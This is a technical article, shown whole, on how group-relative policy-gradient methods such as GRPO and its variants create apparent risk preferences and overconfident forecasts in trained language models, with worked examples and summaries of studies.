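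### Why centring does not create loss aversion

If the group mean worked like a human reference point, moving all the payoffs from gains to losses should change what the model learns. But adding a constant $c$ to every payoff also adds $c$ to the mean:

$$(r_i+c)-(\bar r+c)=r_i-\bar r$$

If $100 is subtracted from each reward in the earlier group of 40, 40, 100 and 0, no response makes any money, but the advantages are still −5, −5, 55 and −45. Dividing them by the standard deviation also gives the same results as before, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the standard deviation. This invariance applies to the training rule, but a model may still react differently to a prompt that mentions losses because of its earlier training on human writing.

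Centring also does not give losses more weight than gains. The two coin flips in the group have an average advantage of 5, 10 more than the sure amount's. If the trainer doubled every negative advantage, the flips would average −17.5 and the sure amount would have −10, so the update would favour the sure amount. The trainer would have to add such a multiplier deliberately, as Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues did.

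In economics, *Learning and Risk Aversion* (Oyarzun and Sarin, 2011) gives a more general test for whether a learning rule is risk-neutral. Oyarzun and Sarin study agents that know nothing about the odds and adjust their choices after each payoff. They prove that a rule is risk-neutral only if the new choice probabilities are linear in the payoff. A rule is risk-averse if each further increase in the payoff adds less to the probability of the chosen option.

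Two of their examples show the difference. Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose a sure payoff of 0.5 or a coin flip that pays 1 or 0, which has the same expected value. Under the Cross rule, the chosen option's probability $p$ becomes $p+(1-p)x$ after a payoff of $x$, and the expected probability of choosing the sure payoff stays at 0.5. The Roth–Erev rule adds each payoff to a running score for the chosen option, and the agent chooses options in proportion to their scores. If both scores start at 1, the expected probability of choosing the sure payoff rises to 0.508 after one round.

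Policy gradients nearly meet the test for neutrality. The logit changes linearly with the payoff, but the probability is a nonlinear function of the logit. This nonlinearity has little effect when updates are small but can matter when they are large.

### When different baselines lead to different places

The proof describes the average update from a given model. But a training run is a single sequence of random updates, and each one affects what the model samples next.

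In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed that the choice of baseline can change where this sequence ends. They compared two baselines that gave equally noisy updates, one above and one below the baseline that minimizes noise. Their agent chose among three options with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and began with about an 88% chance of choosing the option with zero reward. It learned by natural policy gradient, a variant of policy gradient that makes larger changes when the agent chooses an unlikely option.

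With the lower baseline, the agent quickly settled on one option, which in some runs was the one paying 0.7. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs reached the best option, though sometimes more slowly. Chung and colleagues call the first pattern *committal* and the second *non-committal*. Almost any reward exceeds a low baseline, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it just did. Most rewards fall short of a high baseline, which makes the agent more likely to try something else.

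In a simpler test, two options paid 1 and 0, and the baseline was −1. Between 5% and 22% of runs settled on the option that paid 0, and larger steps caused more of these failures. The pattern also appeared in a small maze with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. Agents with lower baselines stopped varying their actions sooner, and those with the lowest baseline got stuck without reaching any goal.

These results show that baselines affect more than the amount of noise. However, they are not direct evidence about risk preferences, since every option in the first two tests had a fixed payoff. Chung and colleagues also found that the agent reached the best option with the baseline most similar to GRPO's, the true average reward. GRPO's group mean is an estimate of the model's average reward on a prompt.

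*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) explains why. Without a baseline, an agent using natural policy gradient can choose a mediocre option several times by chance and become so committed to it that it may never try another. With the average reward as the baseline, the advantage of a repeated choice shrinks towards zero, because the average approaches that option's own reward. The agent then commits slowly enough to keep trying the other options. The paper proves that, given a suitable learning rate, the agent reaches the best option with probability 1.

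"Eventually" can mean a very long time. In one of their simulations, the best of 20 options paid −2.03 or 3.97 with equal probability, for an average of 0.97. The second-best averaged 0.95. The agent began with an 88% chance of choosing the second-best option and took about 8 million updates to move away from it. A test after one million updates would have found the agent avoiding a gamble with a higher expected value.

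Similar guarantees hold for the ordinary policy gradient. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proves that the agent keeps trying every option and converges on the best one. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result to any constant learning rate, provided no two options have the same average reward. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends it to some agents whose options share parameters. A language model is far more complicated than any of these agents, and its training is much shorter than the theorems assume.

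The effect of a baseline also depends on the optimizer. In *Zero Collapse* (2026), an agent learned a task in which the reward drops suddenly past a threshold. Adding a baseline made learning much more stable with a fixed step size, but made much less difference with adaptive step sizes, which are standard for language models.

### The hot stove effect

Research on human and organizational learning describes how chance can lead a learner to avoid risk even if it has no preference for safety. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a stove lid again, even a cold one. A learner that has bad luck with a risky option stops choosing it and never discovers that the option was better than it seemed, whereas one that has good luck keeps choosing it and soon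 corrects its overestimate.

A learner can underestimate an option even if it keeps sampling it. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner that samples an option twice, then ten more times if the average payoff was positive but only once more if it was negative. The option's true average is zero, but the learner's final estimate averages −0.141 when the payoffs have a standard deviation of 1 and −0.705 when it is 5, so the option looks worse the more its payoffs vary. The estimate is too low on average because the first two payoffs make up two of the three observations after a bad start but only two of twelve after a good one.

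The same kind of bad luck can occur in group-relative training. Suppose two of four responses take the sure $40 and two flip the coin. There is a 25% chance that both flips lose. Each flip then has an advantage of −20 and each sure amount +20, so the update favours the sure amount. Every other result favours the flip, and the average over all results correctly favours it by $10. But a model that starts with an unlucky group will flip less often afterwards. Larger groups reduce this risk. In a group of 64 with 32 flips, the chance that the flips average less than $40 is about 11%.

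The model is also more likely to try both options in a larger group. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* notes that the hot stove effect depends partly on whether learners see what the option they rejected would have paid. A group containing both choices provides some of this information. If the model flips the coin 5% of the time, a group of 8 has a 34% chance of including a flip, while a group of 64 has a 96% chance.

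However, the hot stove effect may not carry over fully to group-relative training. In the two-option example, a group containing only coin flips has no net effect on the model's choice, because the advantages add up to zero and every response moves the same logit. A model that gambles too often therefore doesn't get the extra correction from gambling more that the hot stove effect relies on. Early luck could leave the model overcommitted to either option.

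### A preference or a failure to explore?

A model that habitually takes the sure amount displays risk aversion, whatever the cause. But if the cause is poor exploration, the habit should weaken once the model has sampled the gamble enough times, and other training runs may produce the opposite habit. An experimenter can test for this by training for longer and by repeating the training with different random seeds. If the reward is the money won and the model was just unlucky, its choices should move towards the option with the higher expected value.

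Some learners keep preferring a sure payoff to a risky one with a higher average, however long they train. In *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022) simulated a choice between a sure payoff of 1 and a risky payoff averaging 1.5. Their learner moves its estimate of an option a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards each new payoff, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it favours the option with the higher estimate. If $\alpha(\beta+1)$ is greater than 2, it ends up preferring the sure payoff even with unlimited trials, because a few recent losses can always outweigh a long record of good results. With $\alpha=0.5$, this happens when $\beta$ is greater than 3. Policy gradients do not keep estimates like these, but the example shows that a lasting preference for the sure payoff does not by itself prove that a learner is averse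 to risk.

Larger groups are a useful test, but Gong and colleagues point out that, for a fixed number of rollouts, increasing the group size reduces the number of prompts, so the error in the update eventually starts to rise again. An experimenter who increases the group size should keep the number of prompts the same, even though this requires more rollouts.

The experimenter can also make the model try both options. Chung and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient reaches the best option with any bounded baseline if the agent samples every option often enough and reweights the results to correct for the forced choices. A simpler control is to reward every coin flip with its expected value of $50 instead of its actual payout. This removes the randomness of the payout but leaves the expected update unchanged under RLOO or mean-only GRPO. If the model learns to avoid the flip when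 rewarded with the actual payouts but not when rewarded with $50 each time, unlucky flips are the likely cause.

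## The view that dividing by the group's spread changes which gambles are rewarded

Under full GRPO, replacing each coin flip's random reward with its expected value can change the expected update. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which depends on how the gambles in the group turned out. Lucky and unlucky groups are therefore divided by different amounts, so the update can stop being risk-neutral.

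### A long shot in a group of two

Suppose a model chooses between a sure $0.90 and a 10% chance of $10, and its reward is the money it receives. The gamble has an expected value of $1.00, so a risk-neutral agent takes it. A group of two responses changes how often the model gambles only if one response gambles and the other takes the sure $0.90. The table shows the gamble's advantage in such a group.

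| Result of the gamble | Chance | Mean-only GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins $10 | 10% | +4.55 | +1 |
| Wins nothing | 90% | −0.45 | −1 |
| Average | | +0.05 | −0.8 |

Mean-only GRPO makes the gamble slightly more likely on average, as it should, but GRPO makes it much less likely. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation. With two rewards, both quantities are equal in size to half the gap between the rewards, so the result is 1 or −1 however large the gap is. Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ here, so the average is −0.57, which is still negative.

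*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) proves this in general for groups of two. The update rewards an option for its probability of beating the other response, regardless of the margin. The paper notes that Nash Learning from Human Feedback, a method based on pairwise comparisons, has essentially the same reward term.

For a choice between a gamble and a sure amount, this means the gamble's median payoff replaces its expected value. The median of the 10% gamble is zero, so GRPO with groups of two would favour even a sure cent over it. It would also favour a 60% chance of $10 over a sure $9.90, although the gamble pays only $6 on average.

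Ranking options by which is more likely to pay more can even produce a cycle. Suppose there are three options: a sure $3, gamble A, which pays $6 with 45% probability and otherwise $2, and gamble B, which pays $4 with 60% probability and otherwise $1. The sure $3 beats A 55% of the time, A beats B 67% of the time, and B beats the sure $3 60% of the time. If a model learned all three choices from separate menus, no utility function could describe its preferences.

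### Larger groups, and who shares a draw

The same cancellation occurs in a group of any size that contains only two different rewards. Let $h$ be the share of responses with the higher reward, and let $d$ be the gap between the two rewards. The higher reward is $(1-h)d$ above the mean, the lower one is $hd$ below it, and the standard deviation is $d\sqrt{h(1-h)}$. The gap cancels:

$$A_{\text{high}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-h}{h}},\qquad A_{\text{low}}=-\sqrt{\frac{h}{1-h}}$$

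Cheng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give these formulas for correct and incorrect answers in *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization*, but the formulas apply equally to money. If one response among eight gambles and the other seven take the sure $0.90, the gamble's advantage under standard GRPO is $\sqrt{7}$ (about 2.65) when it wins and $-\sqrt{7}$ when it loses. Its average advantage is −2.12, compared with +0.09 under mean-only GRPO. Increasing the prize from $10 to $1,000 raises the average to about 87 under mean-only GRPO but leaves it at −2.12 under standard GRPO.

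When several responses gamble, the mix of rewards in the group depends on whether they share a draw. In some tasks, such as forecasting the same election or making trading decisions that a developer tests on the same stretch of past prices, one random outcome settles every gamble in the group. The gambles then win or lose together, so a group with both gambles and sure payoffs always has exactly two different rewards. In other tasks each response gets its own draw, and one group can contain winning gambles, losing gambles and sure payoffs.

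The next table gives the average advantage of a gamble when exactly half of the group gambles.

| Group size | Mean-only GRPO | GRPO, one draw for the group | GRPO, a separate draw for each gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.05 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| 8 | +0.05 | −0.80 | −0.56 |
| 64 | +0.05 | −0.80 | −0.03 |
| 128 | +0.05 | −0.80 | +0.01 |
| Unlimited | +0.05 | −0.80 | +0.02 |

Larger groups help only when the responses have separate draws rather than a shared one, because the share of winners then settles near 10% and the divisor stops varying from group to group. Vojnovic and Yun show that as groups grow, GRPO's reward term approaches the expected reward divided by a standard deviation that is the same for every option, so the option with the highest average reward is favored again. For this gamble, however, even 64 responses are slightly too few for that to happen.

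A group of eight with four gambles shows why the correction is so slow. If all four gambles lose, which happens 66% of the time, the rewards are only $0 and $0.90, the standard deviation is 0.45, and each loser gets an advantage of −1. If one gamble wins, the standard deviation rises to 3.16, so the winner's lead of $8.30 over the mean becomes an advantage of only 2.62. A rare win therefore increases the number it is divided by, while the more common small losses are divided by a much smaller one.

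### Rare wins and rare losses

If the payoffs are losses instead, the model must either pay $0.90 for certain or face a 10% chance of losing $10. The gamble costs $1.00 on average, so a risk-neutral agent pays the $0.90, and mean-only GRPO favours paying. But in a mixed group of two, the gamble does better 90% of the time, so GRPO gives it an average advantage of +0.8.

This resembles the reversal that prospect theory predicts, but it doesn't depend on the payoffs being losses. Adding $10 to every payoff leaves the group-relative advantages unchanged and makes the choice one between a sure $9.10 and a 90% chance of $10. Neither option can lose money, and GRPO still favours the gamble by +0.8.

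The two menus differ in skewness, the lopsidedness of a gamble's payoffs. Rare large wins make skewness positive and usually put the average above the typical result, while rare large losses make it negative and usually put the average below. In groups of two, or with a shared draw, GRPO responds to how often an option wins, so it penalizes gambles with positive skewness and rewards those with negative skewness. The two effects cancel for a symmetric gamble. In this article's opening choice between a sure $40 and a coin flip for $100, a mixed group of two gives the flip an average advantage of zero, compared with +5 under mean-only GRPO.

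The pattern is also the opposite of what probability weighting produces in people. Someone who overweights small chances buys both lottery tickets and insurance. In these examples, GRPO rewards turning down a favourably priced lottery ticket and going without insurance that costs less than the expected loss.

### The size of the stakes

Multiplying every payoff in a group by 1,000 also multiplies the standard deviation by 1,000, so the normalized advantages stay the same. If a training set mixes choices about cents with choices about thousands of dollars, the large ones dominate under mean-only GRPO, while GRPO gives both the same range of advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation is useful when tasks use arbitrary reward scales, but harmful when a larger number means that more is at stake.

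Dividing by the group's spread also limits how much one outcome can count. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove that no normalized advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in a group of size $G$, which is about 7.94 in a group of 64. As one reward grows without limit, its advantage approaches that ceiling and all the others approach $-1/\sqrt{G-1}$, so the differences among them disappear. Li and colleagues treat extreme rewards as errors that training should resist, but if the extreme reward is a real jackpot, the ceiling keeps most of its value from being reflected in its advantage.

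Dividing by the spread can also amplify a small bonus. Developers often add a bonus to the main reward and multiply it by a small coefficient to limit its influence. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses groups in which every attempt at the main task fails. When the bonus supplies nearly all of the remaining variation, its coefficient cancels out of the advantage, so a bonus much smaller than the main reward can dominate the update.

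Dividing by the group's spread distorts the update even when each option's payoff is fixed. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three options that always pay 0, 1 and 3. The model starts out equally likely to choose each, and training uses groups of two. The correct update changes the three logits in the proportions −4, −1 and +5. The middle option becomes less likely because it pays less than the average reward of 1.33. With the division, the proportions are −2, 0 and +2. The middle option's logit doesn't change because it wins one of its two comparisons and loses the other. If the best option paid 1.1 instead of 3, the average would fall to 0.7 and the correct update would make the middle option more likely, but the normalized update would still be −2, 0 and +2.

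### Why an overconfident forecast is a gamble

The best experimental evidence comes from models that predict chance events. Bereket and Leskovec trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no outcome and rewarded each forecast with the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. A model earns the highest reward on average by stating the true probability.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group contains one forecast of 70% and one of 99%. If the event happens, the 99% forecast scores −0.01 and the 70% forecast scores −0.36. If it does not, they score −4.61 and −1.20. Relative to the 70% forecast, the overconfident forecast therefore gains 0.35 with 70% probability and loses 3.40 with 30% probability, for an average loss of 0.78. As in the insurance example, the gains are frequent and small, while the losses are less frequent and large. Mean-only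 GRPO gives the 99% forecast an average advantage of −0.39, but GRPO gives it +0.4 because it scores higher 70% of the time. A larger group does not solve the problem, because all its forecasts face the same outcome.

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this with a minimal model that chose one of 99 probabilities, from 1% to 99%. They used 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes" answers. GRPO drove the forecasts to 99% in every category with a true rate above one half and to 1% in every category with a rate below it. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between forecasts and actual frequencies after the forecasts are sorted into bins, was 0.239 with GRPO and at most 0.005 with PPO, RLOO and mean-only GRPO.

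They then trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, on data from a real experiment that used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down individual genes in human cells. For each gene, the model had to state the probability that turning it down would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. On genes held out from training, the calibration error was 0.292 with GRPO, compared with 0.036 for mean-only GRPO, 0.038 for PPO and 0.040 for RLOO.

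All four methods were about equally accurate when Bereket and Leskovec counted only whether each forecast was on the correct side of 50%. Dividing by the group's spread changed the models' confidence in their answers but hardly changed which answers they favoured. The GRPO model's validation reward began to fall early in the biology run, but Bereket and Leskovec evaluated it at the same late step as the others to see how the trend would continue. A developer who stopped training earlier would presumably have seen a smaller error.

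Clipping did not cause the problem. In the simulation, GRPO's error was 0.239 whether it used no clipping, a normal clipping threshold of 0.2 or a very tight one of 0.001. Mean-only GRPO's error stayed at 0.005 or below in all three settings.

### How overconfidence feeds itself

Bereket and Leskovec explain the drift with two standard deviations. Let $\sigma_1$ be the spread of rewards in a group when the event happens and $\sigma_0$ the spread when it does not. GRPO divides the rewards by a different one of these in each case, which has the same effect as changing the odds of the event. In a large group the update behaves as if the true probability $q$ were

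$$\tilde q=\frac{q/\sigma_1}{q/\sigma_1+(1-q)/\sigma_0}$$

If the model's forecasts cluster closely around some value $\hat p$, then $\sigma_0/\sigma_1$ is approximately $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$. This follows from the slopes of the logarithmic reward, and the Brier score, which penalizes the squared error of a forecast, has the same ratio. Substituting it gives

$$\tilde q\approx\frac{q\,\hat p}{q\,\hat p+(1-q)(1-\hat p)}$$

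At a forecast of 50% there is no distortion, and the target is the true probability, 70%. When the forecasts reach 70%, the target is 84%, and when they reach 84%, it is 93%. The target keeps rising until the forecasts reach the highest value available. This agrees with the simulation, where the forecasts ended at 99%.

The formula also shows that the target can be too cautious. If the model's forecasts cluster around 30% when the truth is 70%, the target is 50%. For questions with more than two possible outcomes, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *AlphaBet* that the division leaves the target unchanged only if the rewards have the same spread under every outcome. Otherwise it can exaggerate the differences between the outcomes, flatten them, or move probability from one outcome to another. Overconfidence is guaranteed when the rewards have smaller spreads under more likely outcomes.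 This result extends and corrects the account of Bereket and Leskovec, who had suggested that overconfidence would follow for this whole class of rewards.

### Forecasts of real events

Ye and colleagues also ran the comparison on a much larger model, the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air. The model searched a dated news archive to forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. They trained one version with the division and one without it for each of two rewards, the Brier score and the logarithmic score, and kept the data, group size and optimizer the same. The table shows the Brier scores on new events. Lower is better, and the model scored 0.731 before training.

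| Training reward | With the division | Without the division |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

Training with the division made the forecasts worse than those of the untrained model. The share of questions on which the model's top choice was correct did not differ significantly. Part of the gap in the Brier pair comes from malformed answers, which received the worst possible score. Out of 3,188 answers, 121 were malformed with the division and 3 without. The logarithmic pair had 10 with the division and 13 without, so malformed answers cannot explain its gap. In both pairs, the model trained with the division was too confident. The statistical tests cover variation between questions but not between training runs, though the same result under two rewards makes an unlucky run a less likely explanation.

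*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) had already noted the problem. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, with groups of four and the Brier score as the reward. With GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% when they removed the division by the group's spread. These shares do not measure calibration, since some events really are almost certain. But many of the GRPO forecasts were exactly 0 or 1, and the model sometimes gave a probability of 1 while its written reasoning expressed doubt. As in the lottery example, Turtel and colleagues argue, overconfidence brings modest gains most of the time, and the division shrinks the rare large penalties that should discourage it. Without the division, however, some answers mixed languages or broke into gibberish.

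In all of these studies, the forecast was the gamble and its score was the payoff. The researchers did not ask the trained models to choose between lotteries. A model that has learned to overstate its forecasts may or may not take a described gamble with a rare large loss, so the link to displayed risk preferences is still an inference.

### Why right-or-wrong rewards are different

With ordinary verifiable rewards of 1 or 0, a given answer gets the same reward every time. Yang and colleagues prove that, in this case, the division changes only the size of the expected update for each prompt, and the update still raises accuracy, as long as the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The change in size depends on the prompt's difficulty, so the division changes how much easy and hard prompts count, but not which response is best for any of them.

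In the lottery, a mixed group of two also contains only two rewards, but the gap between them varies. It is $9.10 when the gamble wins and $0.90 when it loses, and dividing by the spread makes those groups count equally. With right-or-wrong rewards the gap is always 1, so the division has no difference in size to remove. Even random rewards cause no reversal if they are all 1 or 0 and each response has its own draw. For example, suppose one option gives a reward of 1 with 60% probability and another does so with 50% probability. In a mixed group of two, the first beats the second 30% of the time and loses to it 20% of the time, so GRPO correctly favours the first.

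*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares variants of GRPO for training a model of about one billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After 80 steps, standard GRPO reached 52.6% accuracy. Dr. GRPO, which drops both the division by the group's spread and the adjustment for response length, reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs. Those differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The result is compatible with the theorem, but the test was small and short, and could easily miss a slow effect.

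Partial credit can reintroduce a gamble even when the checker is completely predictable. For example, a programming task might reward the share of tests that a solution passes. If a cautious approach always passes 30% of them, and an ambitious one passes all of them 40% of the time and otherwise none, the ambitious approach has the higher average reward, 0.4 against 0.3. But in a group with one attempt of each kind, the ambitious attempt scores lower 60% of the time, and GRPO gives it an average advantage of −0.2. The uncertainty here comes from the model's own sampling, because it commits to an approach before it knows whether it can finish. Since each attempt succeeds or fails separately, a modestly larger group can correct the reversal. With four attempts of each kind, the ambitious approach's average advantage is about +0.05. Dividing by the group's spread is therefore most likely to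 reverse a choice when groups are very small, when the gamble rarely succeeds, or when one chance outcome decides the rewards of the whole group.

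## The view that training objectives already contain a risk attitude

When rewards are right-or-wrong, dividing by the spread of the group's rewards only changes how much each prompt counts. Several researchers have derived the objective this weighting maximizes, which looks like a utility function with its own risk attitude. Others argue that the losses used to align language models already resemble prospect theory. If they are right, training objectives contain a risk attitude that nobody deliberately chose, and a trained model might acquire it.

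### A utility function over success rates

Let $p$ be the probability that a model answers a given prompt correctly, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In a very large group, the mean reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so GRPO's expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=\frac{\nabla_\theta\,p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right)$$

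Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged, so the first step gives the gradient of the expected reward $p$. The second step holds because $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. GRPO therefore maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, and Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive this result. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) notes that without the division by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the objective is the average success rate.

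If the trainer draws prompts at random, the success rate acts as a payoff and the arcsine as its utility. The utility curve is concave for success rates below one half and convex above it. The next table compares pairs of prompts with the same average success rate. Its last column gives a value analogous to a certainty equivalent, which is the success rate that would produce the same score if both prompts had it.

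| Success rates on two prompts | Average of $p$ | Average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | Equal rate with the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.464 | 0.053 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 and 1 | 0.9 | 2.678 | 0.947 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.498 | 0.9 |

GRPO's objective thus penalises spread when success rates are low and rewards it when they are high. Mean-only GRPO does neither. Divided by $\pi$, the arcsine resembles a probability weighting function from prospect theory. It maps 0.05 to 0.14, while the weighting function with $\gamma=0.6$ gives about 0.13.

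This attitude matters only when improving on one prompt limits improvement on another. Davis and Recht point out that with a single question, maximizing any increasing function of $p$ is equivalent to maximizing $p$. Even with many questions, a flexible enough model maximizes all of these functions by answering every question correctly. The choice of function can still affect which prompts improve first, and which improve at all if training stops early.

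Many versions of GRPO include a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which could make the weights matter at the end of training too. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves that under such a penalty the success rate on a prompt settles above its starting value, but not necessarily at 1.

Mroueh also describes how the advantages of right and wrong answers vary with difficulty. On a prompt with a 90% success rate, a right answer has an advantage of 0.33 and a wrong one −3. Wrong answers are also nine times rarer, so the advantages average to zero, and the larger penalty does not amount to loss aversion. Mean-only GRPO has the same nine-to-one ratio, and the ratio is reversed on a prompt with a 10% success rate.

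Other training rules have different curves. Rejection sampling, which trains only on the correct answers, approximately maximizes $\log p$, which is concave everywhere and so averse to spread at every success rate. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that multiplying GRPO's update by the share of wrong answers, a common way to emphasize hard problems, also makes the curve concave everywhere. Their general recipe for maximizing a smooth function $F$ of the success rate is to multiply GRPO's advantages by $F'(\hat p)\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$, where $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers in the group. *CurveRL* (2026) treats the choice among such functions as a matter of the designer's risk attitude. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of them to $p$ itself.

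### What Dr. GRPO, DAPO and group size change

The slope of the arcsine shows how much a small improvement counts. At a success rate of 5% the slope is 4.6, and at 50% it is 2, so under GRPO a gain of one percentage point on the harder prompt offsets a loss of up to 2.3 points on the easier one. A prompt with a 95% success rate gets the same extra weight as one with 5%. Liu and colleagues called this a "question-level difficulty bias" when they introduced Dr. GRPO, which removes it by dropping the division.

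Dr. GRPO also stops dividing each response's contribution by its length. In GRPO, that division favours shorter responses among the correct ones and longer responses among the wrong ones. A difference between models trained with GRPO and Dr. GRPO could therefore come from either change, so mean-only GRPO is the better comparison for testing the arcsine.

The arcsine describes an idealized version of GRPO. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that real groups give only noisy estimates of the mean and standard deviation, and that implementations skip groups whose rewards are all the same. The weights in the next table follow from Davis and Recht's exact formula for finite groups. Each compares a small gain from a 5% success rate with an equal gain from 50%.

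| Training rule | Weight at 5% relative to 50% |
|---|---|
| Mean-only GRPO, any group size | 1 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 1 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 1.3 |
| GRPO, groups of 64 | 2.2 |
| GRPO, unlimited groups | 2.3 |
| GRPO, groups of 8, resampling each prompt until its answers disagree | 3.9 |

With groups of two, the arcsine disappears and GRPO maximizes the average success rate. But in the previous section, the division distorted choices between random payoffs most with groups of two. The two effects are distinct, and a larger group weakens this distortion while strengthening the arcsine effect. Implementations also add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, and Davis and Recht show that increasing this constant brings the objective closer to the plain success rate.

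The last row relates to DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Bay and Yearick call these silent groups. For a prompt with success rate $p$, a group of $G$ answers is silent with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. They applied this formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. With groups of eight, 44% of the groups would be silent.

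If DAPO discards a group whose answers all earn the same reward and samples a new prompt instead, the relative weights of the prompts do not change, because the discarded group would have contributed nothing to the update. Each batch just contains more groups that contribute. But if the trainer keeps resampling the same prompt until its answers earn different rewards, every prompt contributes equally often, so very hard and very easy prompts gain weight.

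On Big-Math, the division matters less with small groups than with groups of unlimited size. Bay and Yearick calculated how much of the total update comes from problems with success rates below 10% or above 90%. In the unlimited case, the share is 24.7% for GRPO and 13.9% for mean-only GRPO. With groups of eight, it is 17.0% and 14.3%. They then simulated training on 6,000 prompts, each with one adjustable logit of its own. On the quarter of prompts that started out hardest, average success reached 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with mean-only GRPO. In a language model, prompts share parameters, so training on one can improve or worsen performance on another. The simulation does not model this effect.

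Discarding silent groups also biases the advantages in the remaining groups, as Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*. With a success rate of 10% and a group size of eight, about 43% of groups are silent, nearly all because every answer is wrong. In the other groups, the average share of correct answers is 17.6%, so the baseline is too high and the advantages are on average 0.076 too low. On easy prompts the advantages are too high instead, and dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias. Their remedy, which gives hard prompts more weight, improved results on five mathematics benchmarks.

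However, the bias exists only among the mixed groups. Across all groups, including the silent ones, the baseline is correct on average, and mean-only GRPO's average update still points in the direction that raises the success rate. In the example, 57% of groups are mixed, so resampling until the answers disagree makes the average update for that prompt about 1.8 times as large without changing its direction. The discarding rule therefore affects how much each prompt counts, as the arcsine does, but does not make one answer to a prompt more attractive than another.

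### RS-GRPO, a deliberately risk-seeking objective

*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* builds a risk attitude into training on purpose. Its method, RS-GRPO, replaces the average reward on each prompt with an average based on exponential utility. Writing the risk-sensitivity parameter as $\eta$, to keep it apart from decisiveness, the objective and the advantage are

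$$J=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\eta}\log\mathbb{E}_y\,e^{\eta r}\right],\qquad A_i=\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\frac{e^{\eta r_i}}{\frac{1}{G}\sum_j e^{\eta r_j}}-1\right)$$

As $\eta$ approaches zero, the objective becomes the ordinary average reward and the advantage becomes the one used in mean-only GRPO. A large positive $\eta$ moves the objective towards the highest reward the model gets on the prompt, and a large negative $\eta$ moves it towards the lowest.

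If the reward were money, this would be a risk attitude in the usual sense. With $\eta=0.01$ per dollar, the expression inside the outer average gives the coin flip for $100 a value of $62, so training would favour the flip over a sure $55. The risk-averse agent from the first section valued the flip at $38, which is as far below its $50 average as $62 is above it.

With rewards of 1 and 0, the parameter $\eta$ mostly shifts influence from easy prompts to hard ones. If one of four answers is correct and $\eta=2$, the correct answer has an advantage of 0.92, compared with 0.75 under mean-only GRPO. If three of four are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.14 instead of 0.25.

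The label "risk-seeking" can mislead here because it describes how the objective treats the rewards of individual responses, not success rates across prompts. For rewards of 1 and 0, the objective for a prompt is $\frac{1}{\eta}\log(1+p(e^{\eta}-1))$. This is concave in the success rate $p$, so the objective is averse to spread in success rates across prompts. With $\eta=2$, it scores two prompts with 90% success rates slightly above one at 80% and one at 100%, whereas GRPO ranks the pairs the other way.

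RS-GRPO is designed to encourage exploration. In a small test with 100 options, each with a fixed reward, the model began near an option with a reward of 0.6, and the best option had a reward of 1. Training with $\eta=0$ got stuck at 0.6, but training with $\eta$ of 4 or more found the best option. Too large a value slows learning, because the improvement per step eventually shrinks as $\eta$ grows.

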